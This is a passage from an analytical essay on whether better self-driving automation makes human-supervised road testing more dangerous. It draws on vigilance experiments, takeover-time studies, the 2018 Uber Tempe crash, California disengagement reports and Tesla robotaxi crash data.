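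In an experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications with AI assistance of differing quality. Those with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to a summary by the business scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. By that account, a better machine produced a worse joint result, which is the pattern of the valley. However, recruiters judge every application at their own pace and don't have to wait for a rare emergency.

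### Rare hazards and willing searchers

A rested supervisor who distrusts the car may still miss a pedestrian if pedestrians in its path are rare enough. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 with a task resembling the search of X-rayed luggage. People missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did.

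Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, repeated the test with dashboard-camera footage. Licensed drivers watched hundreds of clips, each a third of a second long, and reported whether they saw anything the driver would need to respond to, such as a braking car or an animal in the road. They learned after each answer whether they were right. For 16 people, hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in another. For another 32, the rates were 10% and 1%.

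| Clips containing a hazard | Hazards missed | Missed hazards per 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 91 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 16 |
| 10% | 36.6% | 37 |
| 1% | 56.9% | 6 |

People missed a much larger share of hazards when hazards were rare, but they missed fewer in total because there were far fewer of them. The elasticity of the miss rate with respect to hazard frequency was about −0.3 between frequencies of 50% and 4%, and about −0.2 between 10% and 1%. A valley requires an elasticity below −1. Wolfe's luggage figures give about −0.4, so they don't produce a valley either.

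In the experiment with the rarest hazards, half of the 32 participants read a warning that people often miss rare events and an instruction to look out for them, but this made no significant difference.

Feedback affected the miss rates. When Kosovicheva and her colleagues stopped telling people after each clip whether they were right, people missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, and the difference was no longer significant. When they gave feedback only on missed hazards, the rates were 25.6% for rare hazards and 16.1% for common ones. None of these conditions exactly matches a supervisor's situation. Every time he hesitates and the car brakes by itself, he learns that he could have waited. If engineers also tell him which of his interventions were unnecessary, they may teach him to wait longer.

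#### Why a near-perfect supervisor has more to lose

Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell a hazard from a harmless scene, called sensitivity and written d′, from how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. That second quantity is the criterion, c. In the standard model,

miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a value. As hazards became rarer, from 50% of clips to 4%, sensitivity did not change significantly, but the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. People could see the hazards as well as before, but had become more reluctant to report them. In a test vehicle, the same reluctance would increase misses and reduce the crashes that needless interventions cause. The foggy-road simulator gave a different result for time on watch: drivers became more reluctant to respond there too, but they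 also lost some of their ability to tell dangerous cars from safe ones.

Participants in the clip experiment missed 18% of hazards at the start, so their miss rate could not have risen twelvefold. A test supervisor may start with a much lower miss rate. Suppose she misses 0.2% of failures, as in the first row of the previous section's invented example, and her criterion then rises by the same 0.75. Under the model, her miss rate rises about eightfold, to 1.7%. Because failures have become 12.5 times rarer, crashes still fall by a third. For her miss rate to reach 10%, as it does in the invented example, her criterion would have to rise by 1.6, more than twice the rise Kosovicheva and her colleagues measured.

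The model does predict more crashes for an even better supervisor, one who initially misses fewer than about one failure in 4,000, if the criterion rises by 0.75 when failures become 12.5 times rarer. Nobody knows whether the criterion would move as far for obvious failures as it did for clips lasting a third of a second, and the calculation relies on the extreme tail of the bell curve, which the experiment did not test.

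### When watching does not pay

Supervisors who are able to watch carefully might also decide that it is not worth the effort. Bastani and Cachon use the term "human-AI contracting paradox" for the rising cost of preventing this. Knowledge at Wharton advises managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

The previous section asked how large a bonus must be to keep supervision good enough. If the bonus instead stays fixed, the same illustrative functions from Yin and colleagues imply that supervisors choose effort in proportion to the failure rate. If the bonus is just large enough to induce full effort at 1,000 failures per million miles, supervisors catch every failure at that rate and there are no crashes. At 500 failures, they make half the effort and miss half the failures, which means 250 crashes. At 100 failures they miss 90%, for 90 crashes,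 and at ten they miss 99%, for about ten. Crashes rise until the failure rate has halved and then decline, and the rise is far larger than the prevalence experiments suggest.

An employer cannot easily keep workers attentive by checking their work more cleverly. Yin and colleagues' impossibility result also covers random spot checks and payments that depend on whether several workers agree, because a worker who accepts the machine's output will usually be right and usually agree with the others. Qi and Wang cite a related result by Guan and colleagues (2025) that the most accurate machine may not give the best joint performance because of how people respond to it.

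These are mathematical models of workers who care about pay and effort. A person labelling images loses a few cents by missing an error, whereas a supervisor who misses one may be injured, kill someone or face prosecution. Those stakes should keep the supervisor's effort well above what the fixed-bonus calculation predicts. But they become easier to forget with each uneventful month, and the model does not account for that.

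### Tesla owners who stayed alert

The best evidence against a general collapse of attention comes from real roads. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019) studied Tesla owners who used Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires supervision. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". They concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they anticipated or responded to such situations in time.

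The drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei, a reader of the technology site Slashdot, reports that in 90.6% of the tricky situations they acted before the problem developed, and in 4.5% they responded promptly after it developed. The researchers classed the remaining 4.9% as "other" and recorded no late responses or missed detections.

A miss rate of zero over thousands of situations is much better than anything in the simulators. This may be partly because the researchers found the situations by starting from disengagements. If a driver was looking at his phone while the car drifted towards the kerb and recovered, he would not have noticed a problem or disengaged, so the incident would not appear in the data.

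The tricky situations were also frequent, averaging one every 13 miles over the roughly 112,500 miles the owners drove on Autopilot. By comparison, a supervisor in the first row of the invented example meets one failure in 1,000 miles. The Tesla owners were therefore well inside what Koopman and Osyk call stage two, when trouble comes often enough to keep people attentive. Koopman and Osyk would expect drivers at this stage to do well, so the owners' good record doesn't show what they would do with a car that needed them once a year.

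By contrast, employees in Google's early freeway trial were inattentive. Together, the two findings do not necessarily show that attention declines as trouble becomes rarer, because the Tesla researchers judged responses to difficult situations, while the Google account describes general inattention, which does not always lead to a missed failure.

### Where the measurements stop

Within the range studied, the miss rate rises more slowly than the failure rate falls, or shows no clear change. The prevalence experiments give elasticities between about −0.2 and −0.4, and the constant computers in the flight simulator give one near zero. The evidence supports Koopman and Osyk's claim that people often supervise reliable machines badly. No experiments on detecting hazards directly support the stronger claim that the miss rate climbs fast enough to make a better vehicle more dangerous to test.

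Failures in those experiments were extremely common by road standards. In the clips with the rarest hazards, one appeared roughly every six minutes, and Molloy and Parasuraman's single failure came within half an hour. With eight-hour shifts, the supervisor in the first row of the invented example waits about 40 hours for a failure, which is 80 times that half hour. After the first tenfold improvement, she waits 400 hours. No laboratory keeps volunteers that long, and an elasticity measured over minutes may not hold when failures are months apart.

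Complacency and the rarity of failures could together impair supervision more than any one experiment shows. In the calculation with a near-perfect supervisor, rarity alone raised the share of failures she missed about eightfold, while failures became 12.5 times rarer. If complacency raised that share by another half, it would cancel the gain in safety, and any larger increase would make testing more dangerous than it was before the automation improved. An increase of that size is plausible, but nobody has measured the two effects together in professional supervisors who start out missing almost nothing.

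A large developer could in principle measure the curve on the road. If a hundred supervisors each encountered a failure every ten weeks, they would encounter about 500 in a working year, enough to distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 10%. But a missed failure is by definition a crash, so measuring a 10% miss rate this way would involve 50 crashes.

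## From noticing a failure to regaining control

To prevent a crash after seeing a hazard, a supervisor must recognise that the car will not handle it, choose between braking and steering, get his hands and feet to the controls, and bring the car back to a steady course. The miss rate depends on all of these steps, but the detection experiments in the previous section mainly tested whether people notice a problem.

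### How long each step takes

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) brings together the standard figures accident investigators use for drivers who steer and brake for themselves. Once the driver is looking at the hazard and can tell that it requires action, deciding what to do takes 0.45 seconds on average, and nearly always 0.22 to 0.58 seconds. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes another 0.15 to 0.3 seconds. In total, a driver who expects to brake reacts in about 0.7 seconds, and a surprised driver in 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. Steering reactions are 0.1 to 0.2 seconds faster.

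Drivers react more slowly when they are supervising automation. People with their hands in their laps must first reach for the wheel, which took about 0.3 seconds in one experiment that Paula and colleagues cite. In their own simulator study of 32 drivers, steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, while the team would expect 0.6 to 1.2 seconds from a surprised driver in an urgent situation without automation. Another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that drivers began their first evasive manoeuvre later when the automation was driving.

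Recognising that the car cannot handle a situation also takes time, because a supervisor may wait to see whether it brakes. Paula and colleagues cite an experiment in which the automation did not respond to a vehicle braking ahead, and drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than they did in manual driving. In another study they cite, drivers who were experienced with the system and knew its limits could react about as fast as in manual driving. This is encouraging for trained supervisors, but a test vehicle's limits may change with each software release.

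### A time budget at 40 mph

At 40 mph, a car covers about 18 metres a second. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane and the automation has not detected it. Hard braking on a dry road, at an assumed 7 m/s², stops the car in 23 metres. The table adds the distance it travels before the brakes come on.

| Supervisor | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Time to the van at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
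| Expects the failure | 0.7 s | 36 m | 2.0 s |
| Surprised, but as fast as in manual driving | 1.0–1.5 s | 41–50 m | 2.3–2.8 s |
| Surprised, and slowed by the automation | 2.0–3.0 s | 59–77 m | 3.3–4.3 s |

The last row adds the extra delay from the braking experiment to the surprised driver's reaction time, so it combines separate studies and is only a rough guide. A supervisor who brakes even half a second too late hits the van at about 25 mph.

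On a straight road the supervisor might see the van 150 metres away, but he cannot tell from the car's speed that anything is wrong until the point where it would normally start braking. If the car usually slows for stopped traffic at a gentle 3 m/s², that point is 54 metres from the van. A supervisor who expects a failure has to start reacting at 36 metres, which leaves him 18 metres, or one second, to notice that the car should have started braking. A surprised supervisor has between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds. Either could take over before the 54-metre point, but he would then be doing so for every stopped vehicle.

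The car's driving style therefore affects how easy it is to supervise. If it normally brakes at 2 m/s², it starts braking 81 metres away, and a supervisor who expects trouble has 2.5 seconds to notice a failure. Driving more slowly does not by itself give the supervisor more time. At 25 mph, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² starts braking only 21 metres away, which leaves the supervisor only about 0.4 seconds, although a collision would be less violent.

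### Eyes on the threat and hands on the wheel

The calculation assumes that a supervisor who sees the van will act once the car fails to. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found that many people do not. They ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary balloon car or a filled rubbish bag. In the two experiments where the automation did not respond to the obstacle, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's duty to intervene. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel.

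*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used video of the same 76 drivers to time their reactions. The car travelled at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and reappeared about three seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. Drivers typically showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching it. Drivers with little trust in the automation typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and those with high trust only 1.1 seconds before. Of the drivers who crashed, a third never put their hands on the wheel and about half never steered.

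Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes or make them steer earlier. Nine of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer, but thought the car would go around it. Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 with low trust. Since people rated their trust after the event, the outcome may have affected their answers. The drivers also knew they were on a test track with no other traffic, and may have taken the obstacle less seriously than they would on a public road.

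These drivers were all Volvo employees, but none worked as a test driver. A professional supervisor knows that the car is unfinished and should trust it less, but months without a failure could build much more trust than half an hour did for these drivers. A camera that tracks a supervisor's gaze would not reveal that he is waiting for the car to act.

### Failures with and without a warning

The automation in these experiments gave no warning. Failures of this kind, known as silent failures, leave the supervisor to discover the problem from the road or from the car's movements. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, exposed 30 people to 12 silent failures each in a motorway simulator at 70 mph. The automation switched itself off with a barely noticeable movement of the steering. Drivers took over in all 360 cases, after about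 1.5 seconds on average when they only had to watch the road and read signs, and 2.2 seconds when they also had a touchscreen task. (The paper's text prints these two averages the other way round, contradicting its own finding that the task slowed people down.)

This is close to the best that could be expected, because the researchers had told participants that the automation would fail, and it did so every one to three minutes. Even so, the centre of the car left its lane in 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, including 15 in which the driver had no touchscreen task. Drivers reacted faster on curves than on straights, yet 32 of the 50 departures happened on curves, where the car was harder to bring back under control.

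A timely warning makes a large difference. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), the automation issued a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before drivers met the same suddenly revealed obstacle, and none of them crashed. Nobody crashed in a comparison group that steered for themselves with adaptive cruise control either, so drivers may also stay ready if they keep part of the task. But a takeover request only helps with failures that the automation can detect, and Koopman and Osyk expect it to detect them mainly in the fourth of their five stages.

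Requests to take over can also draw attention away from the road. Studies that Pipkorn reviews report takeover times from 0.7 to 23.8 seconds, which vary partly because people take longer when they are given more time. In her own test on public roads, 30 drivers were free to do other things while the car drove. They all switched off the automation within ten seconds of a request, but after 72% of requests they looked first at the instrument display, where the message appeared. A few took control without looking ahead at all. For up to 15 seconds, or about 270 metres at 40 mph, drivers looked at the road less than when driving manually.

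A test supervisor should already be watching the road when a request comes, but attentive people also look down when something goes wrong. Louw's drivers without the touchscreen task directed 19% of their fixations at the display and steering wheel before a silent failure and 33% in the two seconds after it, while the share on the road ahead fell from 75% to 64%.

### The thousandth stop sign

Koopman separates limitations from misbehaviours. A limitation is a predictable and evident boundary of what the automation does, which the supervisor understands and can comfortably manage. If a car never responds to traffic lights, for example, the supervisor knows to handle every light. Koopman argues that a car that stops at most lights may be more dangerous, because the supervisor cannot tell which ones it will miss. Misbehaviours are actions such as a sudden swerve or unexpected hard braking.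 He regards those that a supervisor cannot reasonably counter as design defects.

In Koopman's main example, which is hypothetical, a supervisor will be ready to brake at every stop sign if the car stops at only half of them. But he doubts that anyone will be ready when a car that has stopped at 999 in a row drives through the thousandth. He expects people to become complacent about one capability at a time, so a supervisor may watch closely at motorway exits, where the car often struggles, and pay no attention to stop signs. At stop signs, the supervisor has then moved from the first row of the time budget to the last, although the failure is no harder to see than before. This kind of change could produce a valley of danger.

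The remaining failures may also differ in kind. Engineers tend to fix common faults first because test vehicles encounter them most often. In 100,000 miles, a fleet would meet a fault that occurs once per 1,000 miles about a hundred times, but would have only about a 10% chance of meeting one that occurs once per million miles. If engineers fix whatever they find, most of the faults left will be rare, but not necessarily strange or hard to catch. For example, a car that cannot recognise a horse on the road has a rare fault, but a supervisor would probably spot the horse at once. Koopman's argument makes it plausible that later failures are harder to anticipate, but he doesn't support it with failure records from successive software versions.

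There is better evidence that unfamiliar failures are harder to handle. *Driver Gaze Behaviour* (DeGuzman, 2019) reports on 16 drivers trained to identify predictable failures. They adjusted where they looked before a predictable failure, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than at an unpredictable one. Repetition also helped Louw's drivers, who responded 0.6 seconds faster to the third failure on each type of road than to the first. At 40 mph, a car travels about 11 metres in that time. Both studies were small, but they suggest that as familiar failures disappear, supervisors will be slower to respond to those that remain.

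### Losing the skill to take over

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control. By Pipkorn's account, designers automate the tasks they find easy and leave operators to monitor the machine and handle whatever it cannot. As the automation improves, operators get less practice controlling the process by hand and lose skill, yet they still have to step in when something has gone wrong and ordinary skill may not be enough.

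Test supervisors can avoid part of this problem by driving manually between test runs. Waymo's specialists already drive manually for parts of some missions, and most supervisors presumably drive their own cars too. This practice should preserve ordinary skills such as braking smoothly and judging gaps. Koopman's warning that people get out of practice concerns owners who rely heavily on automation, and applies less to supervisors who regularly drive manually.

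Manual driving does not, however, give supervisors practice in recognising that the automation is failing, or in taking hold of a wheel that is already turning the wrong way. At ten failures per million miles, the supervisor in the invented example has to do this about once every two years, so the developer would need to stage failures for practice. Some failures also call for a response that normal driving discourages. When Paula and colleagues simulated needless emergency braking, 25 of their 32 drivers failed to override it by pressing the accelerator, although half of the 32 had received information about the system like that in a car's manual.

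### Failures that no supervisor can catch

Practice and attention cannot help if a failure leaves less time than the fastest human reaction. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. If it veers off with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the limit that Paula and colleagues give for steering by driver-assistance systems, it crosses the line after about 0.75 seconds. A supervisor who expects the swerve and has his hands on the wheel could just about keep the car in the lane. With the steering reaction times that Paula and colleagues measured, the car would move 2 to 4.5 metres sideways before he began to correct it. When a bend was too tight for the automation, all 32 of their drivers ended up partly in the oncoming lane.

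Sudden braking can be just as hard to correct. A Tesla driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described the car slowing from 80 mph to about 40 almost instantly on a motorway in perfect weather. A car following closely may hit the braking car before the supervisor can intervene.

Other failures become visible too late for the supervisor to prevent a crash. Suppose a car brakes normally for a pedestrian, then releases the brakes five metres away while still travelling at 12 mph. A supervisor who reacts in 0.7 seconds needs six metres to stop, so the car hits the pedestrian even though he was watching and responded correctly. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that people also blame drivers of consumer cars, even though a sudden failure may not leave them enough time to regain awareness of the situation.

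More rigorous supervision can prepare supervisors who would otherwise be surprised, and so prevent crashes from failures that leave two or three seconds to respond. When a failure leaves less time than a prepared supervisor needs, the miss rate is 100% however many people are in the car, so the supervised crash rate cannot fall below the rate of these failures. If a vehicle has three such failures per million miles, no form of supervision will meet a target of two crashes per million miles. The developer has to remove some of the failures before testing on public roads, or restrict how sharply the automation can steer and how late it can brake.

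## What supervised road testing has shown so far

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the automation failed and how its supervisor did not catch the failure in time.

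### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's automation, on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop with only the supervisor inside. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the automation had driven continuously for the last 19. Herzberg was crossing a dry road with street lights, away from any crosswalk, at about 10 p.m.

| Seconds before impact | Automation | Supervisor |
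|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicts that she will stay out of its lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside its path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
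| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The supervisor braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough, but never registered that she was walking across the road. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her.

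Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², the automation waited one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The supervisor was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked hard if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without trying to soften the impact.

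The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have helped, but Uber switched them off whenever its automation was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the crash in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

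In an emergency, almost everything depended on the supervisor. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input.

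### Whether an attentive supervisor would have stopped in time

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and 243 feet (74 metres) before the point of impact, with Herzberg already entering the next lane. The NTSB calculated that full braking begun within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car in time. That figure looks cautious because it appears to subtract the whole braking time from the time left, although a car covers less ground while braking. If the limit is calculated from distance instead, the supervisor had about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

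Marc Green concludes in *Death By Uber 3* that a supervisor watching the road would probably have hit Herzberg anyway. He objects that the police judged the car's supervisor by the reactions of ordinary drivers, who have not been lulled by reliable automation. In a simulator experiment he cites, people who were driving responded to a vehicle moving into their lane after about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds.

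Even a supervisor who took that long to react, 2.4 seconds from the end of the bend, would have stopped about four metres short of her by braking fully. With gentler braking of 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at under 15 mph. But Green also points to the poor light and to the fact that nobody expected a pedestrian there, and the car would have travelled another 10 metres for each further half-second of delay. When police recreated the scene four nights later, an officer saw a stand-in from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew what he was looking for. An attentive supervisor could probably have corrected the failure, or at least made it less deadly, but with little time to spare.

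### From two people in the car to one

Uber had relaxed its supervision about five months earlier. Until autumn 2017, one person sat at the wheel and watched the road, while a second noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test vehicles. According to Green, some employees had warned against the change.

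Uber gave the simpler tablet and the larger fleet as its two reasons for making the trade between crew size and mileage described earlier. Neither is a measurement of how often the software failed or how many failures supervisors missed.

The NTSB saw the second person as another observer whose presence reminded the first to do her job. Once she worked alone, the supervisor also had to use the tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

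Uber did little to make up for the loss. Its cars had cameras facing the supervisor, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they identified 18 supervisors who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of the Tempe supervisor before the crash.

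She had completed Uber's three-week training, driven the loop 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. As in the incentive models described earlier, her results showed no sign of carelessness, which could have been detected only from the recordings.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the supervisor's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its supervisors weakly and failing to guard against their complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

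Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. The person at the wheel only watched the road and took over when necessary. If they looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager. Uber also cut the maximum time at the wheel from ten hours to four per shift, with a break after two, and gave new supervisors at least 30 hours of instruction before they could operate a car.

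Uber changed the software at the same time. The automation now kept its record of an object's movements after reclassifying it, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second wait. Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on and cut testing back to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It tightened supervision just as it removed a dangerous fault, much as Koopman and Osyk would advise for a vehicle far from mature. But because Uber changed so much at once, no one could tell from its later record which change helped most.

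### What Tempe says about the valley

The crash shows that a developer can relax supervision too early, for reasons that have little to do with safety. It also shows that formal training and a clear rule against phones do not keep a lone supervisor attentive when nobody checks on them.

The Tempe crash gives much weaker support to the claim that improving automation makes testing more dangerous. Testing that claim requires knowing how often the automation failed, and what share of those failures supervisors missed, at two stages of its development. The crash is a single missed failure. Nobody knows how many failures Uber's supervisors caught on that loop, or whether they missed a larger share once they worked alone. A second supervisor might also have been looking at a screen at the wrong moment.

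Even the stage of maturity that Uber's automation had reached is uncertain. If the cars needed real help every 13 miles, according to reports Templeton cited, a supervisor could expect trouble about once a lap. That would put them in Koopman and Osyk's second stage, in which supervisors should stay attentive, yet this one was watching television. However, a fleet-wide average may not reflect how often the cars needed help on one familiar loop. An audible alert had prompted her to take over once on this trip, and she did so within three seconds. If most takeover requests were audible, she could have learned to wait for the sound.

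The failure also occurred in a common situation. Supervisors told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. The automation could sometimes predict those pedestrians' paths if it classified them consistently, so it resembled Koopman's example of a car that stops at most stop signs.

### Reaction times in California

California's records cover many more events than one crash. In the early years of the state's disengagement reports, developers had to report how long a supervisor took to regain manual control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found an average of 0.83 seconds, with a similar spread of times across companies. That is close to the 0.7 seconds a driver takes when expecting to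 brake, so supervisors in the records appear to react considerably faster than most people in the simulators.

Supervisors also took longer to react as automated miles accumulated. Growing trust in the automation would explain this, so the trend is some evidence that experience with a test vehicle slows its supervisors. But the type of disengagement and road also affected reaction times, and both can change as a fleet expands. A slower reaction does not necessarily mean a missed failure, since a few tenths of a second matter only when there is hardly any time to spare.

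The records also leave out failures that supervisors never noticed. Reaction times depend on when timing starts. If the system hands over control, timing can start at its alert, but when a supervisor steps in unprompted, nobody knows exactly when they should have noticed the problem. The Tempe supervisor turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, so by that measure she reacted more than four times as fast as the Californian average.

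### Fewer disengagements, but no fewer accidents

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, examined Californian reports covering 144 vehicles and 1,116,605 automated miles. Developers reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents, or about one disengagement every 210 miles and one accident every 27,000. Disengagements per mile fell as fleets drove more miles.

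These pooled figures mostly describe one company. Google, whose project became Waymo, drove 97% of the more than 600,000 automated miles in the 2016 reports, as Templeton noted in *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*. The pooled accident rate is therefore largely the crash rate of Google's supervised fleet, including crashes that other drivers caused. Google's cars went about 5,000 miles between disengagements in 2016, four times as far as in 2015.

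The accident rate of automated vehicles does not seem to have fallen along with disengagements. Zhao and colleagues cite a statistical study in which the rate appeared constant over time, and Dixit and colleagues found that the number of accidents rose closely in step with automated miles.

Disengagement counts do not measure the failure rate, nor do accident counts measure the supervised crash rate. If they did, a fourfold fall in disengagements with no change in accidents would mean that supervisors had become four times as likely to miss a failure. The elasticity would then be −1, the point where a valley begins, and a supporter of Koopman and Osyk could cite this as evidence.

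### Why disengagement counts mislead

For disengagements that supervisors start, the count per million miles is

disengagements = f × (1 − m) + n

where f and m are the failure rate and miss rate, as before, and n is the number of needless interventions. The count can fall because the automation has improved. It can also fall because supervisors miss more failures, or because they trust the car more and intervene less often without need.

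Suppose, with invented figures, that a car fails 100 times per million miles. Its supervisors catch 98 of the failures and intervene needlessly 200 times, so the developer reports 298 disengagements. A year later the software is no better, but the supervisors trust it more. They catch only 70 failures and intervene needlessly 100 times, so the developer reports 170 disengagements. Reported disengagements have fallen by 43%, while crashes from missed failures have risen from two to 30.

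Zhao and colleagues add that some dangerous moments lead to neither a disengagement nor a crash, only by luck. They expect better automation to make supervisors less aware of the traffic and slower to believe they need to intervene, which would distort the disengagement count more as the car improves. They also warn that judging developers by disengagements encourages them to reduce the number instead of the danger. A company could lower its count just by telling supervisors to wait longer before taking over.

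The ratio of disengagements to crashes also varies widely between datasets. Banerjee and colleagues' data contain about 127 disengagements for every accident. According to *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, a later analysis by Boggs and colleagues covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in California, or about 1,300 disengagements per crash. The tenfold difference more likely reflects which companies were testing and what they chose to count than a tenfold change in how dangerous a disengagement was.

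A developer also cannot safely assume that a falling failure rate will keep falling. Zhao and colleagues point out that a software update can raise the rate sharply even after years of improvement, and a statistical model fitted to past disengagements will not reflect the change until the next failure. This is a serious weakness when deciding on supervision, because the decision always concerns the latest version, which has been driven the fewest miles.

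### Tesla's monitored robotaxis

Newer evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where Tesla opened a robotaxi service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. The monitor usually sat in the front passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals, so supervision was weaker than in California, where a test driver sits at the wheel. Tesla has to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

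Tesla reported nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, according to Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports five more in December and January, for a total of 14. The news site Electrek estimated from Tesla's published mileage that the fleet had covered about 800,000 miles by mid-January, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. At that mileage, 14 crashes work out to about one every 57,000 miles.

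Whether this is a bad record depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Miles per crash | Tesla's crash rate relative to it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 8.8 times | Jacobs |
| Human drivers, adjusted for unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 times | Jacobs |
| Human drivers, minor crashes, Tesla's own figure | 229,000 | 4.0 times | Dagens |
| Waymo without a supervisor | 98,000 | 1.7 times | Dagens |

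The first comparison is the harshest on Tesla and the least fair, because Tesla's list includes minor crashes that few drivers would report to the police, such as two cars reversing into a pole or a tree. It also includes a crash with a bus while the robotaxi was standing still. The second and third comparisons account for minor bumps only by estimating how many go unreported, and they cover the whole country, including motorways, whereas Tesla's cars drove in part of one city. Waymo's figure may be the closest match for reporting and roads, because it comes from another robotaxi fleet in cities. But nobody was supervising those cars, so the figure is a benchmark for Tesla's cars and monitors together and doesn't measure how well Waymo's supervisors performed.

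Chance also makes the rate uncertain, because there were only 14 crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 29 crashes per million miles. Even the low end is well above all three human figures, so the record is a reason for concern about these cars and their monitors, but it is too small to measure precisely how much worse than human drivers they were.

For months, outsiders could not tell what the monitors had done because Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold its crash descriptions as confidential business information. Jacobs noted that this made it hard to separate software faults from late human intervention. One July crash first appeared as property damage only, but Tesla revised the entry in December to show a minor injury with hospital treatment, according to Dagens.

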